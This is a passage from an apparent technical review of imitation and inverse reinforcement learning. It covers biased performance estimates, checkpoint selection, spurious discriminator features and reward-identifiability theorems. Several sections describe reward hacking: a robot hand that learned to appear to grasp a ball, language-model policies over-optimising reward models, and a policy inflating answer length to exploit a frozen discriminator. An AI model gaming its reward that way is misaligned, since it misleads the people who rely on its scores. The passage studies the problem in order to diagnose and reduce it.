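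If so, the comparison favours PAIL. Its policy learned to raise V's predictions, including any that were too high, while GAIL and behaviour cloning never used V. The version of PAIL without the performance estimator would also be at a disadvantage. Even choosing among policies by a noisy estimate can inflate the result. If 100 policies were equally good and the estimator's errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, the one with the highest estimate would appear about 0.125 better than it was. Training against the estimator searches far more than 100 policies.

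The doubly robust correction could in principle remove such errors, but there is probably too little data for it here. PAIL's policy controls 22 of the 30 steps. If its choices differed from the operators' as in the example with two settings, the average squared weight would be 1.25²² ≈ 136. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives a common estimate of how many equally weighted runs would be as informative. For the 198 gas runs in each test split, the estimate is about 1.5.

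The real ratios could be smaller or larger. PAIL sets five types of action at each step. If the policy and operators set each type independently, a probability density 8.5% higher on each one multiplies to a combined ratio of 1.5.

The archive also records the settings the operators chose but not the probability of each choice. Tang and colleagues had to estimate those probabilities, and they don't explain how. They call their estimate of a policy's performance unbiased, but that is guaranteed only if the probabilities are known. The method also fails for a policy that always takes its preferred action, because such a policy has zero chance of exactly matching a recorded continuous setting. Every weight is then zero, and the estimate is just the model's prediction. Unless the evaluation smoothed such policies, this problem affects the reduced version of PAIL that doesn't sample its actions.

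It is also unclear which runs were used for the correction. The whole top tenth went into training, so the test runs come only from the other nine tenths. Suppose a valve setting leads to a score of 0.95 in 30% of runs and 0.5 in the rest, and all of the 0.95 runs but none of the others reach the top tenth. The setting's true average is 0.635, but its average in the test runs would be 0.5, so using only those runs would understate the value of copying the best runs. Adding the training runs would restore the missing successes, but the policy has already learned from them, which breaks the independence requirement and would probably lead to an overestimate.

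The 95% confidence level that Tang and colleagues report accounts for variation between training runs and data splits, but it can't account for an error that the judge makes every time.

The other measures add little evidence about results. Closeness to the high-performing policy measures only resemblance. The variety score goes up when action sequences differ, whether or not the differences help, so a policy that chose settings at random might score well. The F1 score depends on whether the policy moves runs into the top half, which again requires predicted outcomes. The paper doesn't give its formula for F1. If the original halves were the correct labels, a policy that lifted every run into the top half would score 0.67, while one that changed nothing would score 1, so the paper presumably uses a different definition.

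An easy way to check V would be to train a second estimator on runs that neither V nor the policy had used. If the two estimates for the new policy differed, part of the predicted improvement would probably be an artefact of V. Tang and colleagues could also have reported how accurately their estimator predicts the scores of held-out recorded runs. But the two estimators could share some errors. If no recorded run contains a certain combination of settings, both have to extrapolate its effect, and their errors may go in the same direction. Neither would account for a condition that no sensor recorded, and if a simulator generated the runs being scored, both estimates would depend on its accuracy.

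A plant trial would avoid these shared errors, because the score would come from real runs. It wouldn't have to be very large. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the policy raised the average by 0.05, about 63 runs under the policy and 63 under the operators, assigned at random, would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The drawback is the risk of bad runs, so a plant might start by having operators approve each setting.

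### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Designers also need a measure to decide which policy to deploy. They usually train several policies with different hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the algorithm doesn't learn), and each training run produces many checkpoints. Tang and colleagues don't say how they chose theirs.

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, criticised the common practice of choosing hyperparameters by the task's true reward. They argued that if that reward were available, one could train on it directly. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, using behaviour cloning, an adversarial method and PWIL (an imitation method without a discriminator). They then simulated a designer who tries 25 random configurations and keeps the one that scores best on a substitute for the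 reward.

The best substitute for the true reward was the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visited and those in the demonstrations, which measures how far the agent's states would have to move to match the demonstrated ones. Choosing the algorithm and its settings by this distance gave average returns close to the demonstrator's. Using it to stop training early usually helped too. Comparing the agent's actions with the demonstrator's in recorded states worked less well, because that comparison doesn't account for where the actions lead.

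The adversarial agent's total reward from its own discriminator was usually an even worse measure of the policy. Hussenot and colleagues explain that this reward changes during training, so totals from different checkpoints aren't comparable. A poor imitator with a weak discriminator may get higher values than a perfect imitator, which gets D = 1/2 everywhere.

Even with the best substitute for the true reward, these algorithms performed less well than they had seemed to. On four tasks with a simulated hand, each algorithm did much worse when selection used a substitute instead of the true reward. Selection by the true reward can also make imitators seem to beat their expert, which Hussenot and colleagues regard as an artefact of the selection.

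The practice they criticised has continued. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluates each configuration ten times during training, averages the reward over ten attempts each time, and uses the highest average to search for the best settings. If all ten checkpoints were equally good, the highest average would be too high by about half the standard deviation of a single attempt's reward. Testing the chosen policy on new attempts would remove this bias, but the choice would still depend on a reward that a real application may lack.

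Another option is to copy settings from a similar task that has a reward. Hussenot and colleagues found this less reliable than the state distance, especially for adversarial imitation. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1, adversarial imitation with settings chosen on Hopper scored 1.19 there but 0.06 on Humanoid. Behaviour cloning scored 0.91 and 0.45. The source of the demonstrations also matters. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* reports that AIRL's reward formula worked best with demonstrations from trained agents and GAIL's with human ones. A plant with an archive from human operators might therefore choose the wrong formula if it relied on the usual benchmarks.

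The state distance would rank a policy that reached better states than the operators ever did below a faithful copy of them. This is a drawback for a system like PAIL, which is meant to improve on its examples. Hussenot and colleagues used good demonstrations and left suboptimal ones as an open problem.

Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, build the measure into training. Their method, SOIL-TDM, has no discriminator. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's and the expert's state trajectories:

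Σₜ E_π[ ln p_π(sₜ₊₁|sₜ) − ln p_E(sₜ₊₁|sₜ) ]

Here p_π(sₜ₊₁|sₜ) is the probability that the agent moves from one state to the next, and p_E is the same for the expert. A network learns p_E from the demonstrations before the agent starts training and then stays fixed. To get p_π, the method uses Bayes' rule:

p_π(s′|s) = p(s′|s, a) · π(a|s) / π(a|s, s′)

The method learns the environment's response p(s′|s, a) and the probability π(a|s, s′) that a move from s to s′ resulted from action a. The policy π(a|s) is already known. All the updates reduce the same divergence, so a lower value should mean a better imitator. Designers can therefore keep the checkpoint with the lowest divergence.

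Boborzi and colleagues compared SOIL-TDM with three other methods on simulated robots and chose every checkpoint without the true reward. SOIL-TDM matched or beat the others except on Humanoid with two or four demonstrations and on Walker2D with two. Results for the two adversarial methods, OPOLO and f-IRL, varied widely. But OPOLO's checkpoints were chosen by its policy loss or its learned reward, and f-IRL's by its own estimate of a divergence. Choosing them by the state distance that Hussenot and colleagues recommend might have narrowed the gap. SOIL-TDM also remained competitive when checkpoints were chosen using the true reward, so its lead doesn't come only from the selection rule.

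Using one quantity for both training and judging has the same weakness as using V for both in PAIL. If the network for p_E wrongly assigns a high probability to some movement, the agent learns that movement and gets a good divergence score for it. Such errors are more likely with few demonstrations, and Boborzi and colleagues add noise to the recorded states to reduce overfitting. They could check the chosen policies against the simulator's hidden reward, and most did well, but a plant using the method would have no such reward to check against.

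## How the learned target goes wrong during training

Without a true reward to check against, designers may not notice that a policy has learned the wrong thing. The outcome score used to select the examples may leave out part of what the designers want. The discriminator may distinguish the agent's behaviour from the examples by features unrelated to the task. The policy may also shift towards behaviour that a learned model scores too highly.

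### An outcome score that leaves something out

A hypothetical plant needs steam, which it can make in its own boiler or buy from a supplier. Its managers score each run by its profit minus a charge of 1 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but they count only the plant's own emissions.

| | Own boiler | Bought steam |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the carbon charge | 100 | 95 |
| Plant's emissions, tonnes | 50 | 20 |
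| Supplier's emissions, tonnes | 0 | 40 |
| Recorded score | 50 | 75 |
| Score with all emissions counted | 50 | 35 |

Suppose operators bought steam in a tenth of the recorded runs, and the runs hardly differed otherwise. The top tenth then consists of the runs with bought steam, and an agent that imitates them faithfully buys steam every time. The plant's own emissions fall from an average of 47 tonnes per run to 20, while total emissions rise from 51 tonnes to 60. The average recorded score rises from 52.5 to 75, but a score that counted all emissions would fall from 48.5 to 35.

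The training process has worked correctly. The agent matches the examples, so D is 1/2 everywhere. A performance estimator correctly predicts a score of 75, and even a plant trial would confirm the improvement if the managers used the same formula. The guarantee for matched occupancy measures also holds. The agent does as well as the selected runs under every reward, so it scores 35 under the full accounts. Averaging over more runs can help when the best runs were lucky, but it would not help here because bought steam gets the higher score every time.

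This can happen even if the operators weren't trying to hide anything. They may have bought steam only while the boiler was under repair, but selecting examples by score would still teach the policy to buy it routinely.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish this kind of error, where the labels don't match what people want, from a model's failure to predict its labels. One of their examples of mismatched labels is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Their experiments measure only the model's prediction errors.

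### A discriminator that relies on irrelevant features

As an agent improves, its discriminator relies more on differences unrelated to the task, such as the lighting in camera images.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the problem on simulated robot arms, using 100 human demonstrations per task and a discriminator trained on single camera frames. GAIL did well when the arm had to lift a red block. When the researchers added a blue and a green block, which the arm could ignore, every version of GAIL got worse, while behaviour cloning did about as well as before. According to Żołna and colleagues, the discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations.

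Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, GAIL did much better when the agent's training runs began with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer showed whether the data came from a demonstration or the agent. The second test used 25 extra demonstrations that were kept out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the training demonstrations but stayed below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified good human behaviour as the agent's.

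The researchers also tested a perfectly accurate discriminator as the reward, by giving every demonstration frame 1 and every agent frame 0. Agents trained on this reward finished with about half the score of their own method on the simple lifting task, and learned nothing useful with the extra blocks.

That method, TRAIL, needs a set of demonstration frames and a set of agent frames that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each run, when the arm has barely moved. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, an extra term in its objective pushes it towards the wrong answers. This makes it unlearn features such as the starting positions of the blocks. TRAIL also stops the agent's run soon after it appears to succeed, so that successful states remain rare among the discriminator's negative examples.

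With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, while GAIL with the same early stopping scored about 30. TRAIL also coped when the demonstrator's gripper was a different colour from the agent's, a difference that made GAIL worse. But TRAIL needed random changes to the images, such as to brightness and cropping. Without them, its score with the extra blocks fell to about 10. The choice of frames also depends on the task. In the gas data, the first steps already contain valve settings that affect the result, so forcing the discriminator to ignore those steps could remove useful information.

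The agent can't change where the blocks start or what colour its gripper is, so these features make the reward uninformative. If the agent can control an irrelevant feature, the reward can mislead it. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy may then converge on states that don't represent meaningful behaviour. If a cooling fan happened to run at the same speed in most of the 110 selected gas runs, without affecting their scores, the agent would earn reward for matching that speed and might neglect settings that matter.

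PAIL's simulator may also introduce irrelevant differences. If simulated readings are slightly smoother than the real ones in the examples, the discriminator can tell the two apart regardless of what the valves do. Held-out plant runs wouldn't expose this, because they contain real sensor noise too. A better test would replay the actions of good recorded runs in the simulator and check whether their discriminator scores drop.

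### When more information makes a policy worse

A policy can rely on the wrong features even when it is trained without a discriminator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a cloned policy may learn to brake only when the light is on, and therefore never start braking. The policy drives better when the dashboard is hidden, even though it has less information, because it has to use the road ahead.

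To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs for several standard tasks, including the simulated robot Hopper and the video game Pong. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the cloned policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. But those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. On Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but lowered the score.

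De Haan and colleagues cite results from an earlier driving study that show the same pattern. The study compared two policies that drove a simulated car, one of which also received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

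This matters for plants because operators often leave a valve where it is. If they change a setting at only 5% of steps, a policy that always repeats the previous setting matches the recordings 95% of the time, yet never responds to a rise in pressure. PAIL's policy receives previous steps, so it could learn this shortcut. Adversarial training probably gives some protection, since a plant whose valves never move should soon produce readings that good runs don't contain. De Haan and colleagues studied only behaviour cloning, so their experiments don't test whether adversarial training helps.

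One remedy is to train a single policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that contains the real causes of the expert's actions. This search requires either asking the expert what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions, or running the policy with different subsets and comparing the returns. Neither is possible with only an archive of past data, because there is no expert to ask and no way to collect new returns.

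Later methods need less. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires only the ability to choose the state in which a run starts. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never hides an input that influences the expert, and it tests the method on two simple control tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) specifically addresses policies that copy the previous action. Its method learns entirely from recordings, so it is a better fit for a plant archive.

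### Why maximising an estimate favours its errors

A learned score still contains errors even if the outcome score is right and the discriminator relies on relevant features. Picking the highest of many estimates favours overestimates, so a wide enough search can select worse behaviour.

Suppose a plant has 10 familiar combinations of settings, each with a true score of 0.70. These appear often in the performance estimator's training data, so its errors on them have a standard deviation of only 0.02. The plant also has unfamiliar combinations with a true score of 0.50, where the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. Assume all errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate among the familiar combinations then averages 0.73.

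If the search also covers 10 unfamiliar combinations, the highest estimate among them averages 0.65, so the search usually picks a familiar combination and gets 0.70. With 1,000 unfamiliar combinations, the highest estimate among them averages 0.82, so the search almost always picks an unfamiliar one and gets 0.50, even though the estimates for unfamiliar combinations were correct on average. Agents come to exploit a success classifier's false positives in the same way.

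Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90% of the comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

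They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original. One method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. The true score, set to 0 for the original policy, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

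Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted to each setting. Under both formulas, the true score rises and then falls if optimisation continues. With best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

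Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, because random errors of the same size everywhere would not produce it. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model would keep rewarding length even where it no longer helped. If the estimate were instead the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would still rise with the estimate on average, only more slowly. When true scores and errors have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real.

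Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't improve the true score at a given distance from it, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

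Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a data set of M comparisons shows which of two answers is better. If the policy's divergence from the original is at most K, its average gain is at most

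σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K beyond the logarithm can't raise this limit, but it does increase the risk of over-optimisation. Extra data also raises the limit only slowly. At p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. Doubling a large data set justifies increasing K by only about 0.7.

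Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and training smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so this result barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. √(ln M) fit more clearly better for the other two, larger models trained on the comparisons.

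These experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy. The theory also treats rewards as independent, so comparing some answers gives no information about similar ones. A performance estimator for a plant has to generalise between similar valve settings, so the formula shouldn't be used to decide how far the plant's policy may depart from the operators' policy.

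### PARED: freezing and refitting a discriminator

Retraining the discriminator is a partial defence against such errors, because behaviour that it overrates becomes a negative example. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared training with and without this defence. Their system, PARED, trains a language model to answer questions in the style of example answers, and its discriminator uses only eight named features:

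- a score for helpfulness and a score for harmlessness, both from another language model
- the proportions of five topics, which an automatic method finds in the text
- the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. It has only 44 coefficients besides its constant, so a person can read off what it rewards. The language model's reward for an answer is ln D, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

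For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a separate discriminator for each audience but trained one policy for both. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters, on the demonstrations, then trained it further with PARED. In one version, they froze the discriminators after the first fit. In the other, they refitted them throughout training on the original data and the policy's recent answers.

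Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each trained policy's answers against those of the original Qwen model. Win rates exclude ties. The fine-tuned model had a win rate of 79.0% before PARED training began.

| After PARED training | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 1,480 | 648 |
| Held-out AUC | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate when length was not a feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

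With the frozen discriminator, the mean length started at 574 tokens, close to the demonstrations' 532. The discriminator's coefficients show why it rose. For adults, they were +2.57 for length and +2.75 for its square. If an answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, these two terms alone multiply the odds D/(1 − D) by about 10. The products of length with other features also affect the score, some in the opposite direction.

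AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the discriminator scores a randomly chosen demonstration higher than a randomly chosen answer from the policy. A value of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the discriminator scores the policy's answer higher more often than not. At 0.076, it does so in about 92% of pairs.

A freshly fitted discriminator's accuracy should rarely fall far below 0.5, since reversing its coefficients would then make it more accurate. Accuracy that low therefore suggests that the policy has moved past the examples in a direction that an outdated discriminator still rewards. Designers can monitor accuracy without a true reward if they hold some demonstrations out of training.

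The frozen version's win rate fell from 79.0% at the start of training to 58.1%, so optimising the learned reward undid much of the benefit of fine-tuning. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the refitted version in 84.2% of cases, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have favoured long answers, but this bias would probably have helped the frozen version and narrowed the gap.

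Removing length from the features eliminated most of the difference between freezing and refitting. Refitting therefore helped mainly by correcting one exploitable feature. A designer who had seen the coefficients could have removed that feature and gotten nearly the same result. With hundreds of features, or a neural network trained on raw text, the faulty feature would be much harder to find.

The failure also depended on the starting point. When PARED started from the original Qwen model without fine-tuning, answer length stayed close to that of the demonstrations even with a frozen discriminator. The win rates were also closer, at 67.0% with the discriminator frozen and 72.1% with it refitted. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned model already resembled the demonstrations. The first discriminator could barely distinguish that model's answers from them, with an AUC of 0.522 compared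 with 0.831 for the original model, so its coefficients may have reflected small or accidental differences, which training then amplified.

An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the policy matches the examples, either. In the refitted run that started from the fine-tuned model, a separate measure of distance between the two sets of features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even as the win rate improved. Logistic regression on the eight features, their squares and their products can detect differences only in the averages of those terms, and it misses anything the features leave out, such as factual accuracy.

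Despite the paper's title, no human wrote the demonstrations. All the win rates come from a single judge model, and the reported uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. PARED's advantage over simpler rewards also varied. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave a win rate of 73.8%, well below PARED's. On Google's Gemma 3 model, the same reward reached 75.9% and PARED 61.8%. The evidence that refitting stopped the growth in length is stronger than the evidence that PARED is the best way to train a language model.

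Refitting worked because the demonstrations had a sensible length, so each new fit pushed the policy back towards that length. Refitting would not help the plant that buys steam, because the selected runs themselves contain the mistake.

### Refitting a model that predicts scores

Developers can also refit a performance estimator, but they need new outcome scores as well as new behaviour. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining a reward model k times at equal intervals during reinforcement learning would raise the final true score by β · d · ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Going from one round to ten would therefore add about 2.3βd, as would going from ten to a hundred.

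*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in a simulated benchmark. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and the improvements became smaller. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so it is risky to rely on a later refit to correct the damage.

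PAIL doesn't refit its score model V(τ) during policy training. If the policy finds settings that V scores too high, the simulator can't supply the true scores needed to correct V, so the plant would have to run some of those settings and record the results.

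## What successful examples can and cannot reveal about the goal

Refitting a model corrects errors that new data can expose, but other errors would remain even with unlimited examples and perfect training, because different goals can produce exactly the same successful runs. Repeating the behaviour in the same plant doesn't require identifying the real goal. The ambiguity matters when a designer wants to reuse a learned reward elsewhere or improve on the examples.

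### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does adding a constant if all runs have the same length. Potential-based shaping allows much larger changes. It assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The first term of each step cancels the second term of the next, so over an endless run the additions sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every step is the special case in which Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

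Random outcomes also allow a change to the reward that theorists call redistribution. Suppose that after an operator opens a valve, the pressure stays normal half the time and rises half the time. One reward gives 1 for this move if the pressure stays normal and 0 if it rises. Another reverses these values but is otherwise the same. The two rewards represent opposite preferences, but both average 0.5 for the move, so every policy has the same expected return under either.

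Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. Differences between such rewards are harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

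### Two goals that diverge when a barrier opens

A delivery robot moves through a small grid one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. A run ends when the robot reaches the exit.

| Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 (start) | Cell 2 (closed by a barrier) | Cell 3 (exit) |

The exit reward gives 1 for reaching cell 3. The dry-floor reward does too, but deducts 1 for entering cell 2, where the floor is wet. While the barrier is closed, no run can enter cell 2, so both rewards give every possible run the same return. Neither more demonstrations nor scores for failed runs can distinguish them. The best route goes through cells 4, 5 and 6 and returns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 under both rewards at γ = 0.9.

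Then someone opens the barrier.

| Route | Moves | Exit reward | Dry-floor reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through cell 2 | 2 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Around it | 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An algorithm that had inferred the exit reward would now send the robot across the wet floor. If the dry-floor reward was the real goal, the robot loses 0.83 in reward by taking this route. A preference for simple rewards would not have helped, since the exit reward is the simpler of the two.

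An imitator would probably keep going around cell 2, because none of the examples pass through it. This detour is right if the floor matters, but otherwise it wastes two moves. If someone also closed cell 5, the imitator would have no example of a usable route. Recordings made with the barrier open could show which goal is right.

### What different records leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) determines which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of a given type. In the paper, a reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down but don't determine it. In the table, a noisily optimal demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under the best policy and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

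| Record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Runs by an optimal demonstrator | Any reward that makes the same actions optimal in the visited states, with almost no limits elsewhere |
| Runs by a noisily optimal demonstrator | Shaping, redistribution, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
| The exact return of every possible run | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
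| An error-free ranking of all possible runs | At least the above, and multiplication by a positive number |

An error-free ranking can reveal less than one with mistakes. If the ranker makes more mistakes when two runs are close in value, as in the formula that T-REX uses, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the differences are. A perfect ranking shows only the order, which may not be enough to choose between gambles. In the earlier example, gamble A scored 100 or −50 and B always scored 20. Changing the 100 to 1,000 leaves the ranking of results unchanged but raises A's average from −35 to 55, which makes A the better choice.

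These results assume that the demonstrator's behavior exactly matches the algorithm's model of it. The high-performing examples in an archive fit neither of the first two rows well, because they come from several operators and some performed well partly by luck.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that redistribution can make a learned reward useless in a new environment. Suppose the pressure in the valve example rises 90% of the time in another plant. The reward for normal pressure then averages 0.1 and the reward for high pressure averages 0.9, even though no data from the first plant could distinguish the two rewards. In general, wherever the probabilities of the next state differ between two environments, the learned reward's average in the new one can take any value. This can happen when a reward is learned in a simulator and used in a real plant.

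The result applies only if the reward can depend on the next state. Restricting the reward to the current state and action prevents redistribution, but the designers must be right that the true reward has this form. AIRL similarly assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and it also requires the environment to meet certain conditions. Combining data sources can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources reduce the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other doesn't, but most sources from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. They therefore suggest collecting data from several environments.

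### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how people turn their goals into actions. If an algorithm assumes that operators always choose the best setting, it will treat their habits and mistakes as part of the goal.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows how wrong the standard assumptions about a demonstrator's behavior can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The assumption of noisy optimality tolerates the most error. If the demonstrator tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. It ranks all policies correctly only if nothing but the assumed noise level β is wrong. The maximum-entropy assumption behind GAIL and AIRL gives the right ranking only if nothing but its entropy weight is wrong, and the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates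 no error.

In a gas plant, operators may most often choose a setting because it is the default. Even the most forgiving assumption can then fail.

Under these results, a reward is either equivalent to the true one or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far apart two rewards are. They remove differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale, then compare what remains. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if the remaining rewards point in exactly opposite directions.

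A very small change in the observed policy can provably produce an inferred reward almost as far from the truth as possible. This holds for any assumption under which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including noisy optimality and maximum entropy. Suppose a noisily optimal person with β = 1 chooses between two actions whose values differ by 0.01. The better action gets 50.25% of the choices, and the same action would get 49.75% if the person's preference were reversed. An observer would need about 160,000 choices to separate 50.25% from an even split by two standard errors.

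When a demonstrator chooses two actions almost equally often, an observer can't tell how much their rewards differ without knowing how careful the demonstrator was. The difference may be only 0.01, in which case confusing the actions loses only that much reward. But a careless demonstrator with β = 0.01 would choose just as evenly if the difference were 1.

The same paper shows that a tiny error in the discount factor also removes the guarantee. Suppose operators discount at 0.90 and an analyst assumes 0.91. The operators would behave the same under R and under R + 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s). But the analyst's shaping term is 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves a difference of −0.01Φ(s′) between the two rewards at each step that shaping doesn't cover. If a state has a potential of 1,000, the difference is −10 per visit, which could outweigh the rest of the reward. A similar theorem covers errors in the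 assumed environment, where redistribution causes the problem.

These are worst cases, and potentials of 1,000 may be rare in real goals. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results. For example, if only one move in the environment has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. A designer who relies on such a restriction must be sure that the true reward meets it.

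Skalse and Abate (2024) combine and extend these results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about people caused large errors in the inferred reward. The errors were smaller when the assumptions were less wrong, so better models of behaviour can help in practice, even without a worst-case guarantee. Skalse and Abate add that if the aim is only to imitate, the inferred reward needn't match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps the agent learn. GAIL mostly avoids these problems because it doesn't produce a reusable reward.

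### When nothing is known about the demonstrator's reasoning

One could try to learn the demonstrator's way of reasoning from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough for this. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R), and many different pairs give the same one:

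- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner maximises the immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for each action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner minimises the immediate reward.

Any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that for any policy an agent adopts, some reward compatible with the observations makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

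When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The three pairs above take hardly more code than the policy itself, so they are among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably longer. An account with the opposite goals and an opposite planner is about as long as the realistic one, since it adds only two minus signs.

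This part of the argument is less rigorous because program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The basic ambiguity exists whichever language is chosen, and it remains even when the policy is known perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what the person wants or how rational the person is that can't be learned from observation. An outcome score provides one such assumption. If it marks some runs in an archive as good, a reward that ranks those runs last is no longer a serious candidate. The best tenth of an archive therefore contains information about the goal that unlabelled behaviour doesn't, though that information is only as good as the formula for the score.

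### A small training error can hide a bad policy

Designers could train a model directly on known rewards or scores instead of inferring goals from behaviour, but a low average error on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy.

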